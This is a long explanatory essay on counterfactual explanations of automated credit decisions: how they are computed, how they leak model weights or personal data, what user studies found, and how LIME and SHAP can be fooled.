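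Source code is still useful for such a system because it can show which data go into the model, how the authority prepares them, where it sets the cut-off and whether it has added fixed rules. But regulators who obtain source code under the AI Act will face the same limit. Anyone who wants to know how a trained public system treats people should also ask for the parameters, or at least for a way to run the model on test cases.

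Such a request would meet a privacy objection that did not arise in BOSCO, where the Spanish court could point out that the code contained no personal data. A trained model's parameters come from the records of real people, and experts can sometimes recover parts of those records from the parameters. A court would therefore have a stronger reason to impose confidentiality, or to let outsiders query the model without giving them a copy.

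## Writing a counterfactual explanation

A bank can explain a refusal without showing anyone its model. It runs the model again on slightly different facts and tells the applicant which change would have led to an approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that firms explain automated decisions this way in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued earlier that year that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation.

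"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" argues that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that she can do all of this without knowing how the model works inside. This seemed to settle the dispute over secrecy, because a bank can keep its formula and a competitor who reads its letter to an applicant learns very little. The method works as easily on a neural network as on a points table, because the bank only has to run the model.

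The proposal would also have avoided the dispute over thresholds. Wachter and colleagues wanted firms to give counterfactuals for every decision, good or bad, even if an employee had taken part, so nobody would have to prove that a score had lost them a contract.

### Searching for the smallest change

Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal. A loan applicant on £30,000 would presumably also have got the loan with an income of £1 million. Wachter and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest change that produces the desired result, which turns the explanation into a search problem:

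find the x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x stands for the facts on the applicant's file and x′ for an altered version of them. f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term is a penalty for missing that score, d is a penalty for altering the file, and λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. The computer starts with a small λ and finds the x′ with the lowest total penalty, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to y′.

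Euros and years have no common unit, so the distance d needs a scale. Wachter and colleagues divided the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the median value in the data, and added up the results. Minimising this distance tends to change only one or two facts, which keeps the explanation short.

The search is easier to follow on a simpler model than the one in the first section. Suppose a bank calculates

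score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + 0.5 × years at address

and lends to anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant earns €3,000 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for four years. Her score is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so she needs five more points.

Suppose first that the computer may change only her income, and that the usual spread of incomes is €1,000. With λ at 0.1, the best compromise is €1,250 more a month, which brings her score to 7.5. With λ at 1, it is €2,375, for a score of 9.75, and with λ at 10, it is €2,487.50, for a score of 9.975. As λ grows, the increase approaches €2,500 but never reaches it. The bank should therefore round up, or an applicant who follows its advice exactly will fall just short of the cut-off.

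If the computer may change all three facts, and the usual spread is one missed payment and five years at an address, it has more to choose from:

| Change to the file | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €2,500 more income a month | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 more years at the address | 10 | 2 |
| No missed payment | 8 (still a refusal) | 1 |
| No missed payment and €1,000 more income | 10 | 2 |
| No missed payment and 4 more years at the address | 10 | 1.8 |
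| 1.67 fewer missed payments | 10 | 1.67 |

Of the rows that reach 10, the last has the shortest distance, so the formula selects it. But the applicant has missed only one payment, so the change in that row would leave her with minus two thirds of a missed payment, which is impossible.

### Impossible advice

Wachter and colleagues found that a search for counterfactuals can produce unrealistic values. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. Without scaling, the search produced races such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, although American averages normally run from 0 to 4.

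Scaling each feature by its spread removed the impossible grades. One black student would have received an average prediction if the student had both scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and been white. This explanation reveals a racial bias that a reader could hardly have found by inspecting the network's 941 parameters.

Advice can also be impractical, such as telling an applicant to live at the same address for ten more years. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu addressed this problem in work on what they call recourse, a person's ability to change a decision by changing facts within her control. The firm first states which features a person can change and in which direction, and the computer then looks for the easiest permitted change. A regulator could use the same method to count the applicants who have no achievable way to get approved. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse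 and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) adds a different safeguard by searching only along paths through realistic data, so that the suggested combination of facts resembles an actual applicant.

These filters help someone who wants to reapply, but they can harm someone who wants to object. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that an explanation that mentions only what is easy to change may hide that a decision depended largely on race. With such a filter, the law student above would have been told only about exam scores. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) makes the more general point that the facts a firm should not have used tend to be ones people cannot change, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

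### Facts that move together

A counterfactual holds everything else constant, which people often cannot do. Suppose the applicant finds a job in another city that pays €2,500 more a month. She moves, her years at the address fall from four to zero, and her score is 11 − 3 + 0 = 8. The bank refuses her again, although she did what it suggested. She would have needed a job that paid €3,500 more a month.

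The explanation about her address can also overstate how long she must wait. If she stays at that address and her monthly pay rises by €250 each year, she gains half a point a year from her income and another half from her address. She then reaches a score of 10 in five years, although the explanation would lead her to expect ten years.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) objects that counterfactuals tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there. It proposes searching for the smallest set of actions, using a causal model that accounts for how a change such as a new job would affect everything else. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that treating facts as independent makes sense when a person is looking for mistakes in her file. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals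 to check data, since a wrong income does not make an address wrong, but a weak defence of using them as advice.

A bank can avoid the worst of this without a causal model by stating what has to stay the same. "€5,500 or more a month, if you stay at your address and miss no more payments" is only slightly longer than the figure alone, and she learns from it that moving could change the result.

In this example more income always helps, but in a more complex model, increasing a value may help only up to a point. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant who goes past the suggested value could then do worse than before.

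### Who picks the explanation

Every row in the table with a score of 10 is true except the one with the negative payment, and the bank decides which one to send. If the bank leaves the choice to the formula, it still influences the result through the scale. Suppose another lender uses the same scoring rule, but its customers move house more often, so the usual spread in years at an address is 2.5 instead of 5. Ten more years at the address then counts as a distance of 4 instead of 2, while €2,500 more income still counts as 2.5. Both lenders would give the applicant the same score, but if they report only changes to a single fact, the first would tell her to stay at her address and the second would tell her to earn more.

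Barocas and colleagues concluded that measuring a change against the spread of the data is somewhat arbitrary, and that it would be better to measure how hard the change would be for the person. But a pay rise is easy for some people and out of reach for others, and a bank would have to know a lot about an applicant's private life to tell which is true of her. People also do not reliably prefer the mathematically closest counterfactual. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd-workers preferred the closest one in 63.81% of cases. In a second study, 41 people considered credit applications over two days, and the resulting model of their preferences predicted their choices 84.37% of the time.

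A firm may also choose which counterfactual to give according to its own interest. Loans come with different interest rates, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could tell an applicant what to change to get whichever loan earns the lender the most. An applicant who wants a cheap loan might follow that advice without learning that a different change would have got her one.

The choice of counterfactual matters even more to someone who suspects discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, whom the firm would have hired if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. The firm could truthfully mention only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the statement about race even if it does not describe the smallest change. Checking thoroughly for discrimination takes many runs of the model, because it may reject someone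 only for a combination of characteristics. There are 7 combinations to test for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number is limited because enough answers would let someone rebuild the model. The firm would no longer choose what to explain, which seems right, but the process would cost much more than an automatic letter. The proposal is philosophical, and they have not tried it on users.

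### When the model changes first

By the time the applicant earns €5,500 a month, the bank may have raised its cut-off to 11 or retrained its model. Lenders retrain credit models routinely, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. Barocas and colleagues say that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the suggested change gets the loan even if the model has since changed.

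A promise with no time limit would burden a bank that has good reason to change its rule, for instance in a recession. A six-month promise would be easier to keep but would not help much if the applicant needs years to make the change. The Court of Justice did not make explanations binding in this way in CK's case, so an applicant should treat a counterfactual as a description of the rule on the day of the refusal.

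### Experiments with users

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, reports that computer scientists have proposed more than 350 methods for generating counterfactuals. They have seldom tested these methods on people. *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that only 7% of the papers proposing such methods include any user evaluation.

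In March 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues reported three experiments on reapplying after a refusal. In the main one, 100 participants acted as career counsellors for students whom a company had turned down for an internship, and chose courses for them to take before reapplying. Participants saw a counterfactual for some students and, for others, a ranked list of three skills to improve, similar to the short lists of reasons American lenders must give.

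The students' new applications succeeded about equally often with both kinds of explanation, at 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with lists, a difference that could easily be chance. But the course timetable, which the explanation did not account for, sometimes made the recommended courses slow to complete. In those cases, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with lists, where two was the best possible result and three the worst. Most participants just followed the counterfactual. When the timetable suited the advice, counterfactuals were slightly faster, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08. Overall, 74% of participants said they preferred counterfactuals, so a firm that judges its explanations by customer satisfaction may pick the wrong kind.

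Two follow-up experiments bear on how much a firm should disclose. In one, with 100 participants, Upadhyay and colleagues found no significant improvement when they added the relative importance of each skill to the ranked list. In the other, with 102, they found that two counterfactuals led to more successful applications than a list did, though the plans were still slower when the timetable got in the way. The result on importance may not count against the German Federal Court's demand for weights, because these participants were planning courses, and someone who disputes a decision may need the weights for a different reason.

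Röber and colleagues tested understanding instead. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model, and gave them either no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual stated as a range of values. Only the people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those who saw no explanation. But the estimated benefit of a single counterfactual was about three quarters that of a range and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), and the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. The paper therefore overstates its results when it presents them as clear evidence that ranges are superior.

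None of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the model's output for a new house, but ranges made them more willing to leave the decision to the model when they had all the facts about a house. That may be good when estimating house prices, but a person who has been wrongly refused a loan does not need more trust in the model.

In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations that listed each feature's influence (p = 0.0152). Six participants described counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read, while twelve praised rule-based explanations. The common assumption that laypeople find counterfactuals easiest to understand is therefore doubtful.

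These experiments measured planning, preference and understanding. They did not test whether a counterfactual helps refused applicants get wrong decisions overturned, which is its most important purpose under the GDPR.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested in CK's case that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. It also referred to guidelines that call for "real, tangible examples", which a counterfactual provides. But the Court reasoned that people must be able to understand why a decision went against them before they contest it, and a single counterfactual does not always tell them why.

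Suppose the bank tells its applicant only that she would have got the loan with €2,500 more a month. This is true, but it does not mention the missed payment, because removing that alone would not have got her the loan. If the payment record is a mistake, her score should be 8, and she needs only €1,000 more a month. She also does not learn that the bank counted her years at the address, so she will not think to object to it.

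Huang and Grote make a similar point about a woman whose bank has her debts or income wrong. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it mentions the wrong figure. If the applicant here has lived at her address for 14 years and the file says four, she would notice the error from the sentence about ten more years but not from the one about income. Showing her the data is simpler and safer, and she can demand that data anyway under the general right of access.

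A counterfactual can also be evidence that a rule is unlawful, but not that it is lawful. If changing only a person's race changes the result, the decision depended on race, and the firm needs to justify that. But Wachter and colleagues warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They thought statistics on many decisions were a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

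A firm should therefore send a counterfactual together with the facts it used, and preferably more than one. For the invented applicant, the bank could write:

> Your score was 5, and we require at least 10. We used your income of €3,000 a month, one missed payment, and the four years you have lived at your address. We would have approved the loan if you had earned €5,500 or more and the other facts had been the same. Without the missed payment, €4,000 would have been enough. Please tell us if any of these facts is wrong. This was our rule on the day we refused you, and we may change it.

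This letter comes close to what the German Federal Court asked for, because the applicant can subtract one income figure from the other and see that one missed payment counts as much as €1,500 of monthly income. A competitor who obtains the letter can work this out too.

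## Measuring how much of the model an explanation gives away

The bank's last letter contained no equation, but a competitor who got hold of it could recover most of one. The bank's rule was

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + 0.5 × years at address

and it lent to anyone who scored at least 10. The applicant scored 5, so she was 5 points short. This is a linear score, which multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a score, the change she needs in a single factor equals the shortfall divided by that factor's weight. A competitor can turn this around and divide the shortfall by the change:

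| Factor | Change that closes the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousands of euros) | +2.5 | 5 / 2.5 = 2 |
| Missed payments | −1.67 | 5 / −1.67 = −3 |
| Years at address | +10 | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |

One applicant's complete set of counterfactuals therefore reveals every weight. Keeping her score secret hardly protects the model, because the competitor can assume a shortfall of 1, which gives weights of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1. Her file then scores 1, so the cut-off must be 2. These are the bank's numbers divided by 5, so a copy that uses them approves and refuses exactly the same people.

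The bank would not send the complete set of changes, because one of them is impossible. Its letter mentioned an income of €5,500, or an income of €4,000 without the missed payment. From these and her score, a competitor can work out the weights of income and missed payments. To work out the weight of years at an address, he also has to know whether everyone starts with a fixed number of points. A letter to someone who has lived at her address for a different number of years would show him that.

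The adequate letter about the two-factor credit model, with its debts and house moves, gives away even more. It tells the applicant that she scored 87%, and would have scored 97% without the debt and 92% without the moves. A competitor who guesses that the bank uses logistic regression can convert each probability p back into z, which equals ln(p / (1 − p)), and get 1.90, 3.48 and 2.44. So the debt subtracts 1.58, each of the two moves subtracts 0.27, and someone with neither has a z of 4.02. The true numbers are 1.5, 0.3 and 4, and the estimates differ only because the letter rounds scores to whole percentages. The letter also gives the 95% cut-off, so the competitor's copy of the model makes the same decision as the bank about every possible applicant.

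For a model this simple, that letter reveals almost as much as the equation, though it looked like a less revealing substitute. LG Bayreuth's order to state what the score would be without each fact has a similar effect, because anyone can use those figures to calculate the weights in a linear or logistic score.

### Giving fewer or vaguer answers

The bank can give a range instead of an exact figure. If it tells the applicant that she would have needed "€2,000 to €3,000 more" a month, she knows roughly what to aim for, but she can only work out that the weight of income is between 5 / 3 = 1.67 and 5 / 2 = 2.5.

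But the range narrows when applicants compare letters. Suppose another applicant is 3.9 points short and needs €1,950 more. The bank writes "€1,000 to €2,000", so the weight must be at least 3.9 / 2 = 1.95. A third applicant is 6.1 points short and needs €3,050 more. Her letter says "€3,000 to €4,000", so the weight is at most 6.1 / 3 = 2.03. Anyone who sees both letters can work out that the weight is between 1.95 and 2.03. The bank can make the comparison harder by leaving out the scores, but then applicants cannot see how far they fell short.

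Sending one counterfactual instead of several also gives away less of the model, though the choice of counterfactual still reveals something. Suppose the bank always reports the smallest change to a single fact, measured relative to each factor's usual spread, and tells the applicant to stay at her address for ten more years. A competitor learns that each year at an address is worth 0.5 points. He also learns that the pay rise needed would have been a bigger change, so the weight of income is at most 2.5.

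How much a single counterfactual reveals depends on how the bank measures distance. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear models. With the measure that Wachter and colleagues chose, which adds up the changes to each factor, someone copying the model generally needs one more counterfactual than the model has factors, so four for the bank's three-factor model. If the bank minimises straight-line distance instead, one is enough, because the nearest approved file differs in every factor, in proportion to that factor's influence. With the same spreads as before, the applicant would need €519 more a month, 3.2 more years at her address and 0.78 fewer missed payments, and all three weights can be worked out from those changes.

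The proof assumes that every factor can take any value. Real letters would reveal somewhat less, because some factors, such as the number of missed payments, must be whole numbers. Adding a safety margin to the advice, so that a small change in her circumstances does not undo it, doubles the copier's work. If he knows the size of the margin, he then needs four counterfactuals and four ordinary decisions with the measure of Wachter and colleagues.

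These numbers are too small for a limit on queries to help much. Even if a bank answers each applicant only once, within a day it will have sent enough letters for the recipients to work out a linear score by sharing them.

### Copying more complex models

Most real models are harder to solve by hand, so researchers train a copy and test how closely it matches the original. They usually measure agreement, the share of cases in which the two give the same answer.

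A model can be copied without any explanations. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, another company that hosts models, and then queried them as an outsider would. The services returned precise probabilities as well as answers. The researchers used these probabilities to solve for the unknown numbers in logistic regressions, as shown above, and to tell one branch from another in decision trees. Without the probabilities, they could still build copies that matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. A firm that tells people their exact scores therefore already reveals something about its model, and it reveals slightly more with each extra decimal place.

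Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations that give the gradient, which is how much the output would change after a tiny change in each input. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. They also tested neural networks that recognise images, and found that gradients cut the number of queries needed to copy a small network about a hundredfold, but only about tenfold for two larger ones.

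In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used counterfactuals to copy neural networks trained on data about people: American census incomes, reoffending records from Florida, and credit card debts in Taiwan. They received one counterfactual per query and trained the copies on both the queries and the counterfactuals. With 250 queries, the copies agreed with the originals at least about 90% of the time.

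A high agreement rate can overstate how much of a model has been copied. About three quarters of the people in the census data earned $50,000 or less. A copy trained on 8,059 plain answers agreed with the original 81% of the time, but it was right about people's real incomes only 76% of the time. Answering "$50,000 or less" for everybody would do about as well, and the copy had probably learned to do that. On these data, then, 81% agreement is close to no copying at all. When Aïvodji and colleagues assumed that the copier knew nothing about what typical applicants look like, agreement after 1,000 queries was only 84 to 86%. A rival lender would do better because it has plenty of applicants of its own.

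Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, asked for a counterfactual and then for the counterfactual of that counterfactual. The two points lie just on either side of the model's boundary, the first approved and the second refused. One such pair is enough to copy a linear model perfectly. For neural networks, the method outperformed earlier methods when queries were few, but its lead shrank as the number grew. It also requires the bank to tell approved customers how they could have been refused, which a bank has little reason to do.

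In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) used counterfactuals only for refused applicants, as a bank would issue them. They trained the copy to treat these counterfactuals as cases close to the decision boundary rather than as ordinary approvals. This raised the copy's agreement with the original model on realistic test data to between 94% and 99%, from about 90% with the method of Aïvodji and colleagues.

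| Experiment | Model copied | What the copier received | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Logistic regression, census incomes | Exact probabilities | 1,485 | 100% agreement |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Decision tree, German credit data | Exact probabilities | 1,150 | 100% agreement |
| Milli and colleagues | One-layer network, handwritten digits | Gradients | 1 (784 without gradients) | As accurate as the original |
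| Milli and colleagues | Small neural network, handwritten digits | Gradients | 10 (1,000 without gradients) | 95% of digits read correctly |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Neural networks with one or more hidden layers, three datasets | One counterfactual per query | 1,000 | 92–99% agreement |
| Wang and colleagues | Any linear model | A counterfactual and its own counterfactual | 2 | 100% agreement (a proof) |
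| Dissanayake and Dutta | Neural networks with two small hidden layers, four datasets | Counterfactuals for refusals only | 400 | 94–99% agreement |

The networks in the last rows are tiny by current standards. Dissanayake and Dutta also worked out how much harder copying becomes as the number of factors grows. For a smoothly curved boundary around the approved cases, the copy's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d − 1)), where n is the number of counterfactuals and d the number of factors. With 3 factors, doubling the number of counterfactuals halves the error. Halving it takes 32 times as many with 11 factors and about 1,000 times as many with 21. The error fell faster than this in their tests, so the formula probably makes copying look harder than it is.

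They also point out that copying has a use other than theft. Applicants could pool their letters to estimate their chances before applying, so those likely to be refused could avoid both the refusal and handing their data to the lender.

### Exact copies and recent defences

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) extends exact copying from linear models to decision trees and models made of many trees, a type that many lenders use. It presents the first method that uses counterfactuals to copy these models so that the copy gives the same answer as the original to every possible input. A tree changes its answer at sharp thresholds, such as an income of €2,800, and the nearest counterfactual lies at one of them. The method therefore requires counterfactuals that are the smallest possible change. In many settings it needs far fewer queries than the earlier tree-copying method, according to *SoK*,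 a review by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026).

The review covers 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. It finds no type of explanation that is always dangerous and no defence that always works. It also warns that many experiments changed the attack method as well as the explanation, so it is hard to tell how much the explanation contributed. Large models take many queries to copy, even with explanations. In one experiment on an image network, gradients cut the number of queries needed for 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still far more than the number of letters any bank will send.

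Adding small random errors to explanations does little to stop people copying the model. In one test, the errors changed the accuracy of the copies by no more than 0.65 percentage points. Differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that no single record has much influence on the result, worked better. It brought the performance of copies trained on counterfactuals closer to that of copies trained without them.

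A bank could hardly add random noise to the figures in the letters it owes under the GDPR, because they have to describe the rule it actually applied. If the true income threshold is €5,500 and noise turns it into €5,300, an applicant who gets a raise to €5,300 will be refused again. Ranges and rounding up are safer because they leave the statement true. "We would have approved the loan at €6,000" is correct, although it may discourage someone who could have reached €5,500.

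Some methods of generating counterfactuals in effect round up the changes an applicant needs to make. Dissanayake and Dutta tested one that looks for realistic files, which tend to lie well inside the approved region. Copies of the model built with 200 queries agreed with the original 82% of the time, compared with 96% with ordinary counterfactuals. This protects the model better, but an applicant who follows the advice has to change more than the bank requires.

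*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) hides a mark in the explanations, without changing their quality, so that the owner can recognise a copy of the model trained on them. This could deter someone who wants to sell the copy as a service. As Aïvodji and colleagues had pointed out, it does not work against someone who uses the stolen model internally, as a rival lender would.

Query limits are more useful for complex models than for linear ones, because copying a complex model takes hundreds or thousands of answers. Almost all the experiments assume a web service that responds to any invented file. A bank's website comes close to this if it lets visitors try different incomes and explains every result. The bank can cap the number of tries, but a copier can spread them over many accounts, and a few hundred tries look much like ordinary use. The bank is safer if it explains only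 real applications from people whose identity it has checked. Removing explanations altogether would not stop a determined copier, who can change one fact at a time and see how the score changes.

### OpenSCHUFA

In 2018, thousands of people in Germany tried to uncover SCHUFA's secret score by pooling its replies to their access requests. The Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, which campaigns for open data, and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, started the crowdfunded project, OpenSCHUFA. After ten months, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany (2018) counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA made through its website. More than 3,000 people donated the reports they received. Data journalists at *Spiegel Online* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*.

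According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the journalists found that older people, women and people who moved less often had better scores. They also learned that SCHUFA had released four versions of its score since 1997. The same person could get quite different scores from different versions, so a refusal might depend on which version the bank had bought.

This was useful journalism, but it did not produce the formula. Someone copying a model in a laboratory can change a person's age and nothing else. The journalists had only real people's data, and older people usually also have older bank accounts, so it is hard to tell whether age or the age of the account raises the score. Two thousand reports are also few for separating the effects of more than 250 criteria, especially when they cover several versions and industry scores. The donors were volunteers and probably not typical borrowers.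 AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* explains that, to protect donors, the project did not collect their names, addresses or dates of birth and asked for more general demographic details instead. That was the right choice, but it removed information that a score might use.

The biggest obstacle was that the 2014 ruling let SCHUFA leave the weights out of its replies. If the 2,000 donors had received the kind of answer that LG Bayreuth later ordered, the journalists could probably have calculated the weights of most of the facts in the reports. A similar campaign against an agency that still keeps its formula secret would have a much better chance of succeeding today.

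### Exposing other people's data

An explanation can also reveal personal data, including the data of people who have nothing to do with the decision. In the simplest case, a firm uses the most similar customer it approved as a realistic counterfactual. "You would have got the loan if you were 43, earned €3,870 and had lived at your address for 11 years" may then describe a real customer, such as the applicant's neighbour. Otto and colleagues cite researchers who make the counterfactual less specific until it fits several people, which lowers its quality somewhat. A firm can avoid the problem by calculating a change to the applicant's own file instead of using another customer's.

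An explanation can also help an attacker guess whether a particular person was among the past customers whose records the firm used to train the model, because models often behave a little differently on records they learned from. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test that relied on the distance between a person's file and her counterfactual. On data about American home loans, it found about 5% of the people in the training data when set to wrongly flag 1% of those outside it. In several other settings, it did hardly better than guessing. For most credit models the danger is small, since the attacker learns only that someone was once a customer. It would be more serious for a model trained on fraud investigations, because being in the data would mean that officials had investigated the person.

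An explanation can also reveal the applicant's own data if it reaches someone else. For example, a bank might list how many points each factor contributed to her score: income 6, missed payments −3, address 2. If she shows a landlord this list but not her file, anyone who sees it and knows the model's weights can divide the points by the weights to find that she earns €3,000 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for four years. The review by Oksuz and colleagues includes an attack of this kind on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submitted invented files to learn how the explanations related to the data, then worked backwards from other people's explanations to their data. In another study, researchers could guess a person's race or sex from an explanation even when the model had never received that information, because other factors are related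 to it.

Differential privacy in training protects past customers, but it doesn't protect an applicant whose letter reaches the wrong person. Firms should therefore guard stored explanations as carefully as the data behind them, with encryption and limits on who can open them. This is especially important in Germany, where section 37a requires firms to keep the information for a year.

### What each level of disclosure costs

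The cost to secrecy depends at least as much on the kind of model as on how much the firm says about it.

| What the firm discloses | Simple score (linear, logistic or a points table) | Complex model (many trees or a neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| The data used and a ranking of factors | Little from a few letters | Little |
| The exact score | Little from one letter; the whole formula once people pool slightly more scores than there are factors | Little from one letter; a good copy may take thousands |
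| One counterfactual, given as a range | Little from one letter, but the range narrows as people compare | Little, even from many letters |
| Exact counterfactuals, or the score without each fact | Most or all of the weights, from one letter or a handful | Little from one letter; a few hundred can give a close copy of a small model |
| The factor weights | Nearly everything | There are no fixed weights to disclose; those for one person describe the model only near her file |

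A letter explaining one refusal reveals very little of a complex model, because it describes only a tiny part of it. Firms often defend their most complex models as their most valuable secrets, but a general claim that one such letter would expose a neural network is weak. The claim is stronger for a simple score, which one good letter can be enough to reveal. But a simple score is also the easiest kind of model for a competitor with its own data to build independently.

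A court or authority judging a secrecy claim can ask the firm what kind of model it uses, how many explanations it sends out each year, and whether outsiders can choose which files it explains. A lender whose model has several hundred decision trees and who writes to 500 real applicants a year can safely give each of them one or two exact figures. But if the lender also puts an unlimited loan calculator with exact counterfactuals on its website, anyone who makes enough queries can copy the model, and a court could reasonably let the lender switch to ranges in the calculator.

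## Checking that an explanation matches the model

The invented bank's letters were easy to check because its scoring rule was shown beside them. A real applicant gets only the letter, which comes from the firm whose decision she may want to contest. If a bank refused her because of her nationality but wrote that her income was too low, the letter would look normal. She might find out only if she earned more, applied again and was refused again.

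A letter that gives false reasons for a decision is unlawful, but that rule is hard to enforce when only the firm can see the model. Even an honest firm can get the explanation wrong, because it has to use a second program to estimate the reasons for a complex model's decision. That estimate may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes what actually determined the model's output.

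### How LIME and SHAP explain a score

LIME and SHAP are among the most popular programs for this. Both work without looking inside the model: they feed it altered versions of a person's file and record how the score changes. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe how LIME works:

1. It creates many altered versions of the applicant's file.
2. It gets the model's score for each one.
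3. It gives more weight to the versions that are most like her real file.
4. It fits a simple linear formula to these scores and reports the largest weights in that formula.

In the two-factor credit model, the applicant has one debt and two moves and scores 87%. If LIME uses only files extremely close to hers, it estimates that each debt lowers her score by about 17 percentage points and each move by about 3.4. The five-to-one ratio is right. But removing her debt would raise her score by only 10 points, and a second debt would lower it by 27, because LIME fits a straight line to the model's curve. The firm chooses how close the files must be, and including more distant ones would change the estimates.

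SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It starts with a comparison file and changes the facts to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order. A factor's share is its average effect. Compared with someone who has no debts and no moves and scores 98.2%, the applicant's result breaks down like this:

| Order of the changes | Effect of the debt | Effect of the two moves |
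|---|---|---|
| Debt first | −5.8 points | −5.4 points |
| Moves first | −9.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Average | −7.8 points | −3.4 points |

The two averages add up to 11.2 points, exactly the gap between the two scores. LG Bayreuth's method of removing one fact at a time does not have this property. But SHAP needs far more calculation, because twenty factors can come in more than two quintillion orders, so the program usually has to work with a sample of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an exact shortcut for models made of decision trees.

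The explanation also depends on which file the bank uses for comparison. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has also moved twice, the moves get no points and the debt gets all 9.8. The arithmetic is correct with either comparison, so a bank that did not want to discuss house moves could choose the second one without writing anything false.

### Explanations made to mislead

Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg concluded in 2022 that explanations produced after the decision are "highly problematic in an adversarial context" (quoted by Yadav and colleagues). A refusal is adversarial because the bank has an incentive to give an explanation that leaves the applicant nothing to contest, since a candid one could help her prove discrimination in court. With LIME and SHAP, the bank can do this without lying, by choosing among several defensible settings.

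A firm willing to cheat can go much further. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that many of the altered files do not resemble real people. LIME might, for example, create a 22-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. The researchers trained a detector to tell real files from artificial ones and used it to switch between two rules. A discriminatory rule decided the real cases, while a harmless rule answered whenever the file looked artificial. Because LIME and SHAP rely heavily on artificial files, their explanations described the harmless rule.

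Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The hidden rule used race alone in the first two datasets and sex alone in the third. They report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race or sex as important for any of the test cases. This is strong evidence that a clean LIME or SHAP report does not rule out discrimination. The test reveals little about how often firms cheat. The trick also leaves a detector and a second rule in the software, where an inspector could find them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the trick.

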